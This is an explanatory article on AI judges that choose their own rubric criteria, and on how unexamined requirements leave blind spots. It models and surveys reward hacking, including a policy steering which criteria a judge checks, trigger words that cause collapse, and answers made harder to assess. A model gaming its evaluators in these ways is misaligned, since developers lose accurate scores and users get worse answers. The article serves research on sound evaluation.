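# Blind spots in AI judges that choose their own evaluation criteria

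## How AI judges came to choose their own criteria

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to rank and train models. Many judges now use a list of requirements that a model wrote. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such a list can fail. When asked about the capital of France, a model correctly names Paris but then says Paris is in Asia. The list covers only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

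Researchers call the list a rubric and each checkable requirement on it a criterion. For every criterion the judge returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Yang and colleagues combine these verdicts in the simplest way, as the share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$S=\frac{v_1+v_2+\cdots+v_m}{m}$$

Here $S$ is the score, $m$ is the number of criteria, and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the judge's verdicts on them. If the only criterion concerns the capital, the Paris answer scores 1. With a second criterion about the continent, the same answer scores one half. Coverage is the share of important requirements that the criteria include, and the single criterion left one out. One omission may be chance, but it is a blind spot if the judge predictably fails to examine that requirement.

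Blind spots matter most when the score trains a model. In reinforcement learning from a judge's scores, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question, and the judge scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four answers that all name Paris, but two of them put it in Asia. If the judge checks only for the name, all four score 1. No score differs from the average, so training does nothing to discourage the mistake.

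A policy may also raise its training score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. To detect it, they need a reference score from a stronger or independent check that the policy does not train on. The reference score is better evidence of quality than the training score, but it is still not ground truth.

### From human-written rubrics to self-chosen criteria

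Rubrics come from educational measurement, and language model developers adopted them fairly late. Until about 2023, developers mostly relied on holistic judgements, in which a person, or a reward model trained to imitate people, preferred one answer to another without giving reasons. (A reward model is any model that turns an answer into a score for training or selection.) *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the move to explicit criteria through work from 2022 and 2023 such as Constitutional AI, which steered a model with a set of principles written by people.

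People wrote those criteria, which is expensive. For HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Few developers can do that for every set of training questions. In TICK, a cheaper method from 2024, a language model turns each instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to 130,000 instructions and trained a policy on the resulting scores.

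In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on criteria from several sources and compared their scores on held-out HealthBench questions. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. The score was 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote after reading a reference answer, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without one. When the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer and just rated each response from 1 to 10, the policy scored 23.9%. So a model can write criteria about as well as physicians if it sees a good answer first. Without one, its criteria are less effective, but still much better than giving the judge no rubric.

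In both of those projects, the list exists before the judge reads anything. In two projects from the spring of 2025, the judge writes its own criteria. One of them, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles, then a critique based on them, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. In a preliminary test on hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time with no principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, improved from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the correct verdicts, which a working judge does not have, so the filtered results show how much a judge could gain if it could select good principles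 itself.

The researchers then trained DeepSeek-GRM to choose its principles, giving it a reward of +1 when it scored the best answer highest and −1 when it did not. This rewards principles that lead to the right ranking on the training examples. Leaving out a relevant principle affects the reward only if it changes the ranking.

A month later, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a judge of the same name that compares two answers. Following its instructions, the judge first classifies the question. If the question calls for reasoning, as in mathematics or coding, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a rubric, assigns weights and justifies them before comparing the answers. The best version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks for reward models, against 77.7% for GPT-4o. Much of the appeal of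 such judges is their accuracy on standard tests.

In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish rubric-based reward models by whether people, another model or the reward model itself supplies the criteria. They also warn that a rubric without an important requirement can mislead even when the judge's comments read well, which applies to the Paris case. Most recently, judges have gained discretion over evidence. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe judges that retrieve documents, run code or inspect files before they decide. Some of these judges also choose when to stop.

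### Five steps, and a choice in each

Judging can be divided into five steps. A current AI judge may have discretion in all five, whereas older judges had little in any of them.

1. Propose criteria. Somebody or something has to write down what a good answer needs, and the Paris rubric failed at this point. The designer decides what the writer gets to see. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, one version of the writer saw only the instruction, and another also saw sample answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. On 50 instructions that the researchers rated by hand, the lists based on sample answers were more comprehensive, at 82.0 against 74.0. When GPT-4o rated 500, they were less comprehensive, at 64.8 against 69.2. Both evaluations preferred the lists based on sample answers overall, but on coverage itself they disagree.

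2. Select some. A writer can propose more criteria than a judge can afford to check. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to write long research reports, and their system selects by spread. It scores the current answers on each added criterion, deletes any criterion on which all answers get the same score, ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps the top of the list. A requirement that every answer meets drops out, which is sensible, since it cannot tell the answers apart. A requirement that every answer fails drops out by the same rule. The system does keep a separate initial list throughout training, so the loss affects only criteria that it adds later.

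3. Gather evidence. A judge that reads nothing except the question and the answer has no choice to make here. A judge with a search engine has to decide which claims to look up, and a claim it does not look up gets the benefit of whatever the judge already believes.

4. Grade. Even with a fixed list the judge may control how much each item counts. Gunjal and colleagues tried it both ways. In one version the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the marks, with a weight of 1.0 for "essential" criteria and 0.3 for "optional" ones. In the other the judge saw the whole list with its labels and gave one overall rating. The overall rating produced the strongest results. It also means that a criterion can be on the list and still have almost no effect on the score, and the number alone will not reveal it.

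5. Stop. With a fixed checklist the judge stops at the last item. An agent that gathers its own evidence may stop whenever it considers the matter settled, and whoever writes a rubric also stops at some point. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues have between 7 and 20 criteria.

If no one proposes a requirement at an early step, even careful grading will miss it unless the judge can go back and add it.

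### When the criteria are fixed

Self-chosen criteria are criteria that the judge, or a model working for it, writes or selects instead of receiving them from people. There are three kinds, which differ in when the criteria become final and what the model that chose them has seen by then. Evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to the others.

The simplest kind of list is written once per task. A model reads the question, perhaps with a reference answer, and writes a rubric that stays the same for every answer and throughout training. The Paris rubric and the lists in *Rubrics as Rewards* are of this kind, as are checklists that a model derives from sample answers, if they are final before training begins. The answer under review cannot influence such a list or prompt anyone to notice that something is missing from it. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*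 (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), most methods that train on rubrics construct them independently of the policy's training, and most experiments on blind spots also concern this kind.

Other systems revise the criteria during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from an existing rubric. At each training step, a separate model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns differences the rubric doesn't yet cover into new criteria, about eight per question. The model is instructed to base each criterion on something in one of the two answers being compared, not on its own knowledge. This keeps the additions relevant but makes it hard to add a requirement that both answers ignore. Some 2026 systems also train the rubric writer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues propose one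 in which a single model alternates between writing answers and writing rubrics for them, while a separate, fixed judge grades the answers.

Answer-dependent criteria are criteria the judge picks after seeing the answer, so the answer can influence them. DeepSeek-GRM works this way by design, since it generates its principles from the question and the answers together. RM-R1's criteria can also depend on the answers, because both answers are already in its input when it writes the first criterion. Its instructions ask for criteria that suit the question, and it writes the rubric before the verdict, but that order does not show that it chose the criteria before it began evaluating the answers.

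Systems that revise criteria during training also make the criteria depend on the answers being judged, because they draw new criteria from the current answers and then use them to score those same answers. But a whole group of answers shares the revised list, so each answer influences it less than it would influence a rubric that the judge writes for that answer alone.

### Why designers want adaptive criteria

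The plainest reason not to keep one good list of criteria, despite these risks, is that a general list misses what is specific to the task. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed set of generic criteria, such as that the response is concise and contains correct information, did worse than rubrics specific to each question. They attribute this to the generic criteria missing each question's particular requirements and typical errors. A rubric for one question can also be too thin. Rezaei and colleagues describe a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric requires only limewater that turns milky. An answer that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

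They also give the argument a mathematical form. Suppose that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them on the rubric and some missing from it. Let $g_U$ be the training step that the policy would take if the judge scored true quality, $g_R$ the step that it takes under the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

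The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities react to a change in its parameters $\theta$. The last factor is the total weight of the criteria the rubric omits, so each true criterion the designer adds with the right weight tightens the limit. A large omission allows a large error but does not always cause one. For example, if the policy never places Paris in Asia, omitting the criterion about that causes no error. The result does not cover the harm from adding a wrong criterion.

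In their experiments, training with added criteria improved results by up to 8% over static rubrics alone. People had written the static rubrics, with about 10 criteria per question in the general set and 18 in the expert set, so the improvement suggests that human-written lists have gaps too.

The other reason for adaptivity is that a criterion that separates good answers from bad ones early in training may stop doing so once the policy has learned to meet it. When all the answers get the same score, GRPO has nothing to learn from, as in the Paris example. Chen, Jiang and colleagues counted how often this happens on 100 fixed questions. The share of questions on which every answer got the same score stayed between 27% and 32% up to training step 800, and reached 44% at step 1,000. The system in this test was already revising its rubrics on a fixed schedule, so the figures support the claim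 that scheduled revision may not keep up. They do not compare scheduled revision with a static list, although people cite such figures against static rubrics. The researchers also point out that scores can be identical because the answers themselves have become alike.

Designers who want adaptive criteria rarely give up fixed ones altogether. DR Tulu keeps its initial list, and *EvoRubric* (2026) describes a persistent base rubric to which the system adds criteria it discovers in the policy's answers. After researchers on the checklist project saw policies produce an overview of a response instead of the response itself, they added a requirement to all 130,000 lists that the response address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

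### The comparison with diagnosis

Physicians also decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when they know enough. If they never look for a finding, it can't correct their first idea. Two diagnostic errors are particularly relevant to AI judges. Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early impression and adjusting too little afterwards. Premature closure means accepting a conclusion before adequately checking the alternatives.

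The comparison with a physician is closest for an agent that decides when to stop gathering evidence and for a judge with answer-dependent criteria, which can form an impression of the answer and then choose standards that agree with it. A judge that uses a list written once per task has no early impression of the answer to anchor on, although the model that wrote the list may have settled too soon on what the question was about. The judge's position is also worse than the physician's because a policy in training can change in response to whatever the judge leaves unexamined, whereas a disease does not change in response to the tests a physician tends to skip.

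## How an unexamined requirement can be exploited

When a judge has time to check only part of an answer, how it chooses that part determines whether a policy can gain by neglecting the rest. A small model is enough to work out when the policy can gain this way.

### A model of partial checking

An answer has $m$ equally important requirements. Here $m$ counts everything that matters, including requirements that nobody has put on a list. Let $s_i=1$ if the answer meets requirement $i$, and $s_i=0$ if it does not. The judge examines $k$ of the requirements and picks requirement $i$ with probability $p_i$, so the probabilities add up to $k$. Assume for now that it grades everything it examines correctly. Its score $S$ is the share of the examined requirements that the answer meets, while the true quality $Q$ is the share of all requirements that the answer meets:

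$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i s_i,\qquad Q=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[S]-Q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i-\frac{k}{m}\right)s_i$$

If the judge treated all requirements alike, it would examine each with probability $k/m$. Every bracket would then be zero, and so would the gap for every answer. No other set of probabilities achieves this, because an answer that meets only requirement $i$ has a gap of zero only if $p_i=k/m$.

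The score exceeds quality when the policy mainly meets the requirements that the judge examines often, and training pushes the policy to do this. If the policy instead meets requirements without regard to how often the judge examines them, its scores are about right on average, even with uneven probabilities, because the bracketed terms sum to zero.

Suppose there are ten requirements, the judge always examines the same four, and the policy can meet any five but no more. Before training, the policy meets two of the examined requirements and three of the other six, so its score is 2/4 and its quality is 5/10. These are equal, so the judge appears perfectly accurate. But an answer that happens to meet a third examined requirement scores 0.75, and training makes such answers more likely. Eventually the policy meets all four examined requirements and one other, so its score is 1.0 but its quality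 is still 0.5.

If the judge instead draws four requirements at random for each answer, every $p_i$ is 0.4, and the expected score is $0.4\times5/4=0.5$ whichever five the policy meets. A single score can still be far off, because the answer gets full marks by luck about once in 42 draws and zero equally often. Random drawing also rewards improvement. A policy that learns to meet a sixth requirement raises its expected score to 0.6, in proportion to its quality. Under the fixed list, a policy that already meets the four examined requirements gains nothing from meeting a sixth.

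Making the selection only partly random leaves much of the gap open. If the judge always examines three particular requirements and draws only the fourth at random from the remaining seven, a policy that meets those three and two others has an expected score of $(3+2/7)/4$, or about 0.82. Random drawing also can't select a requirement that isn't on the list, so in the Paris example the continent would still have $p_i=0$.

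### When the answer affects what the judge examines

With answer-dependent criteria, the probabilities depend on the answer $y$, so $p_i$ becomes $p_i(y)$. The policy can then raise its score by meeting requirements that the judge tends to examine, or by getting the judge to examine requirements that it already meets. If training changes the answer from $y$ to $y'$, the change in expected score splits exactly into these two parts:

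$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i(y)\,[s_i(y')-s_i(y)]\;+\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_i [p_i(y')-p_i(y)]\,s_i(y')$$

The sum on the left is the gain from meeting other requirements while the checks stay the same, and the sum on the right is the gain from changing which requirements the judge checks. The sum on the right can be large even if the policy has learned nothing about the task. Suppose the policy meets the same five requirements throughout, but learns to write in a way that draws attention to them. If the judge then picks its four criteria from those five, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.0. With a fixed list, the policy would have to meet four particular requirements to get that score, but here it can meet any four if it gets the judge to choose them.

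This kind of gap is also hard to find by counting which criteria the judge uses. Suppose half of all answers meet requirements 1 to 5, the other half meet 6 to 10, and the judge always draws its four criteria from the five that the answer meets. Over all answers, it examines each requirement 40% of the time, as a random draw would. Yet every answer scores 1.0 with a quality of only 0.5. The condition $p_i=k/m$ has to hold for each answer separately, not just on average.

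An answer's influence on which requirements the judge checks can also hurt the policy. A judge that reads the answer and then looks for its likely faults gives scores below the true quality. If the answer fails five requirements, the judge could use all four of its checks on those and return a zero. Even then, a policy can raise its score by making its faults harder to suspect.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a similar distinction between an agent that shifts effort towards what the evaluation covers and one that reduces the coverage by producing work that is harder to assess. They conjecture that agents start reducing coverage only above some level of capability, but support this with only a partial analysis. The model here needs no such threshold. If several answers to one question lead the judge to different criteria, training favours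 the answers that led the judge to easy criteria, whether or not the policy has anything resembling a strategy.

### Random errors and predictable ones

Judges also make mistakes about the requirements they do examine. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the judge passes an unmet requirement and $\rho^-$ the probability that it fails a met one. If the judge draws requirements evenly and its mistakes depend on nothing else, then

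$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,Q$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, uses the same relation for answers that are simply right or wrong. With both error rates at 20%, an answer that meets five of ten requirements has an expected score of 0.50, and one that meets six has an expected score of 0.56. Meeting the extra requirement therefore raises the expected score by 0.06 instead of 0.10. Random errors of this kind shrink the gap between expected scores but don't change which answer's is higher, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1.

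A predictable error depends on a property of the answer, so a policy can learn to produce that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared predictable and random errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly made training take longer to reach a similar result. In other runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, and levelled off at 64.3% correct. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and ended at 0.6%. With a perfect checker, it reached 85.6%.

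The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the outputs in which the word tends to appear. For each word or phrase, they averaged the true advantage of the outputs containing it, which measures whether those outputs were better or worse than others in their group. Common phrases associated with worse outputs led to collapse, while common phrases associated with better outputs led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with worse outputs usually disappeared before the policy could learn to use them.

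The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. When the checker accepted wrong sums within a certain distance of the right one, training stalled. When it accepted sums within that distance only above or only below the right one, it made fewer errors at first, but the final result was worse, apparently because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot. So a developer who finds that a judge is highly accurate on a fixed set of answers still knows little about how its remaining errors will affect training.

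Even partial unpredictability can help. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. That is one result on one arithmetic task, and their survey also has evidence against a simple rule that random errors are safe and systematic ones dangerous. In one study, randomly flipping the reward lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, with a fixed training length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In another, incomplete programming tests raised the training score but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged, and the false passes did not grow over 800 steps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors of this kind, which it distinguishes from injected errors because they come with a test suite already in use.

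A blind spot is easier to exploit than a trigger word in one respect, because the policy only has to stop meeting a requirement and does not have to stumble on anything unusual. However, the judge does not reward the policy for stopping, so the policy gains only if neglecting the requirement makes others easier to meet, as in the worked example, where the policy could meet no more than five requirements.

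### Why several judges can share an omission

Adding judges helps only if they don't always make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss it is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, but if the judges are identical, it stays at 30%.

The 2.7% figure also applies only if one objection is enough to stop the flaw. Under a majority vote, the flaw gets through whenever at least two judges miss it, which happens 21.6% of the time even with independent judges. Averaging the scores of judges with the same habits reduces noise but leaves every $p_i$ unchanged. Averaging helps if the judges examine different things. For example, five judges with four fixed criteria each could cover each of ten requirements exactly twice, and their average score would equal the true quality even though each judge is entirely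 predictable.

Real judges fall between independent and identical, and several measurements put them uncomfortably far from independent. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of effectively independent judges:

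$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For $n=9$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho=0.39$, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges at that correlation can never raise it above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. Suppose the three judges above share a single verdict 39% of the time and otherwise decide independently. All three would then miss the flaw about 13% of the time, five times as often as if they always decided independently.

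Using more accurate judges does not solve the problem, because they tend to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a set of answer comparisons, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more strongly correlated errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found little difference between same-company and cross-company pairs of leading models, so using models from several companies may not help much. Combining leading models with weaker open ones added independence. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open models raised this to 3.8. But a majority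 vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on those comparisons, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

A missing criterion can be worse than a wrong verdict, because judges that share a rubric will all miss a requirement it omits, every time, however different they are as models. Even on criteria that are present, a shared rubric does not guarantee independent checks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave identical criteria to ordinary language model judges and to Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted verdicts, without written reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its error 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. To make omissions differ, a developer has to vary who or what writes the criteria, not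 just the graders.

### What economists know about partial measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a closely related problem in economics, in which an employer pays a worker for several tasks but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills the tests cover.

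In their simplest case, a homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. Without attention to detail, the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all effort into it, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. This result assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks.

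Less extreme cases call for a weaker bonus. Let $B_1$ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and $B_2$ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. If measurement is exact and the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of additional effort on the unmeasured task rises. Suppose both tasks have a value of 1. If they compete for the worker's attention and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, the employer should pay 0.5 for the measured task. If working on one makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the employer should pay 1.5. For a policy in training, a lower rate of pay would mean weaker pressure from the judge's score, for instance fewer training steps.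 The policy's good habits from earlier training correspond to what the worker does "without a bonus."

Wang and Huang apply this theory to AI. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, partly to score well on the evaluation and partly because it values the true objective. They prove that it puts less effort than it ideally should into every aspect the evaluation omits. They add that omissions multiply as an agent gets more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 things to check and twenty create at least 210. Their claim that this makes reward hacking inevitable goes too far where they count any single overall score as covering only one aspect of quality. $Q$ in the model above is also a single number, and training on it would leave no blind spot. Blind spots depend on whether the score responds correctly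 to each requirement, not on how many numbers the judge reports.

An employer has to decide whether to tell workers what it will measure. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, examines the same choice for tests, which he compares to police on a road. Drivers who know where the police are slow down only there. Drivers who don't know may slow down everywhere, or may decide that the risk of a fine is too small to matter. Lazear concludes that it is better to announce the exact content of a test to people who find learning hard, while a vaguer standard works better for abler students.

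The ten requirements can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that mastering a requirement is worth 1 to a student if the test includes it and nothing otherwise. If the school announces the four it will test, those are worth 1 each and the others nothing. If it draws four from all ten, each is worth 0.4. If it announces seven and draws four from them, each of the seven is worth about 0.57. A student masters a requirement whenever it is worth more than it costs:

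| Cost of mastering one requirement | Four announced | Four drawn from an announced seven | Four drawn from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 mastered | 7 mastered | 10 mastered |
| 0.5 | 4 mastered | 7 mastered | none mastered |
| 0.8 | 4 mastered | none mastered | none mastered |

At a cost of 0.5, the compromise does better than either extreme. If the seven change from one round to the next, the compromise resembles the police crackdowns that Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) analyse in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*. They show that irregular periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime.

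A judge that always examines the same criteria reveals them to the policy through its scores, even if it never announces them. By Lazear's reasoning, a fixed list may suit a weak policy that rarely meets any requirement, while random checks may suit a stronger one. This is an extrapolation from students, and training has no sharp point at which more effort stops being worthwhile. The closest equivalent to a student's effort is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may outweigh a small expected reward.

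Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. One perfect check every ten steps was enough to restore most of the progress when training had stalled. Training that had collapsed needed one every two steps, and in most cases the policy still produced the trigger alongside correct work.

### Where the model may fail

In the worked example, the policy has a fixed capacity and every requirement takes the same effort. Suppose instead that the policy has five units of effort and that the examined requirements are easy ones, such as formatting, that take half a unit each. It can then meet all four examined requirements with two units and three others with the remaining three. Its score reaches 1.0 and its quality rises to 0.7, so training has improved the answers, though by less than the score suggests. If the examined requirements take 1.25 units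 each, they use up all the effort, and quality falls to 0.4.

Requirements also differ in importance. If requirement $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the weights add up to 1, the gap vanishes when $p_i=k\,w_i$, but that may be impossible. For example, if avoiding a dangerous drug dose accounts for 0.4 of an answer's quality and the judge examines four requirements, it would have to check the dose with probability 1.6. The best it can do is check the dose every time, rather than leave it to a random draw, and also make it count for more in the score. More generally, a judge can correct for uneven checking by counting each requirement it examines as $w_i/p_i$ and adding up these values for the requirements the answer meets. The expected score then equals the true quality as long as every probability is above zero. However, individual scores are noisy, because requirements that the judge seldom examines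 have very large values when it does examine them. The correction also requires knowing the weights and the probabilities, which is hard when the judge chooses its criteria after reading the answer.

Finally, the model assumes that the policy can meet any combination of five requirements, but real requirements are often linked. An answer that works through a problem carefully tends to be both accurate and coherent, so checking accuracy also protects coherence. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but it persists if the measured aspects of quality don't fully determine some neglected one. Requirements can also conflict. A judge that gives credit for every side effect an answer mentions encourages long answers. If patients also need an answer short enough to use, and the judge never examines length, each gain on the examined requirement makes the answer worse on the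 unexamined one, and quality can fall even if the policy has effort to spare.

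## What self-chosen criteria leave out

Most questions have no complete list of the criteria an answer should be judged on, so researchers measure what a model leaves out by counting how much of an expert-written list its criteria cover. The main studies all examine criteria that a model writes before the judge sees the answers under review, usually once per task.

The share of expert criteria counted as missed depends heavily on what counts as a match, so a percentage means little without that definition. *RubricRAG* (2026) treats an expert criterion as missed when no generated criterion is similar enough to it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts a match only if the generated criterion would accept and reject essentially the same answers as the expert one. Under this rule, a criterion requiring a detailed explanation does not cover one requiring the explanation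 to mention a particular concept. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared lists of criteria written by three models with expert lists for 105 HealthBench questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.5 under one definition of a match and as low as 0.1 under another.

Their own test needs no matching. A model answers a question, then edits its answer as little as possible so that it passes every generated criterion. A judge scores both versions on the expert list:

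$$Q=\frac{\text{expert criteria passed after the edit}-\text{expert criteria passed before}}{\text{expert criteria failed before}}$$

If the first version fails eight expert criteria and the edited one fails six, $Q$ is 0.25. A generated list that covered everything would bring $Q$ close to 1. $Q$ was zero for lists by Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and small but statistically significant for lists by Claude Opus 5. However, edits that made an answer fail the generated criteria also substantially lowered its expert score. The two kinds of list apparently agree fairly well on what ruins an answer but poorly on what would improve it. The test is severe because the edits are minimal, and the editing model adds nothing the list doesn't require.

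### The same judge with different lists

To measure how often a better list of criteria changes the verdict, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing benchmarks in which people had marked the better answer. They kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways: the instruction had several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse answer looked better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long; or the reasoning had faults that weren't visible in the final answer.

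For each instruction, two annotators separately wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only criteria with consensus behind them. Most lists ended up with four to six. Each judge then compared the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human preference:

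| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a rubric, some judges score below the 50% that tossing a coin would give, because in so many of the pairs the worse answer looks better. Replacing the self-written rubric with the human one adds about 27 points for most judges and 22 for Gemini-3-Pro. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Support Vector Rubrics* with their own instructions and another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and found a gap of 24 points. The newer GPT-5.4 still scored only 60.3% with its own criteria.

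Most of the gap comes from the rubrics that judges write, rather than from mistakes in applying them. Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs, and they were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini itself scored 83% and 54%. Judges also make mistakes with good rubrics. In one case, the judge noted that an answer failed a mandatory criterion but preferred it anyway for its better explanation.

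More computation did not help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per question instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57%. Repeated revision changed accuracy by about a point at most. But using just two criteria drawn at random from each human list raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%. Models seem to produce similar criteria when they write more lists from the same instruction.

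The 27 points apply to pairs chosen for difficulty. On three general benchmarks for reward models, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with its own criteria. Chen and colleagues report a similar loss for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, another set of answer comparisons, where naively generated rubrics lowered its accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. A poor list of criteria can therefore be worse than none if it replaces an overall impression that was already sound. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies trained with model-written rubrics did much better than those trained with a bare rating. But training a policy and choosing between two finished answers are different uses of a rubric, and good results in one don't guarantee good results in the other.

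### Requests that should not be taken at face value

Under the strict matching rule, the five rubric-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best method starts from general criteria that people curated. Longer lists were not reliably better. One method averaged 13 criteria per question, about twice as many as the human lists, and still missed 60% of the human criteria.

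The researchers attribute the gap to requirements that an instruction implies but does not state. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks, and an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon. Their most telling cases are flawed requests. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for another kind of database, handling "all the cases". That isn't realistic, and the human rubric requires the answer to say so and to state what it does support. The model's rubric requires specific software libraries and a specific design pattern. Using that rubric, the judge rejects an answer that is open about its limited scope and accepts one that falsely claims to be complete.

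Another user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

Judges that write their own rubrics lose the most accuracy on safety. When a request asks for sexualised content about a real celebrity, the human rubric requires a refusal, while the model's requires vivid detail. Gemini-3-Flash judged about 90% of the safety pairs correctly with human rubrics and 25% to 29% with its own, depending on the method. Part of this gap comes from how the developer asks for the rubric. Gemini-3-Flash judged 50% correctly with the instructions of Sun and colleagues, which tell the model to think of likely failures before it writes any criteria.

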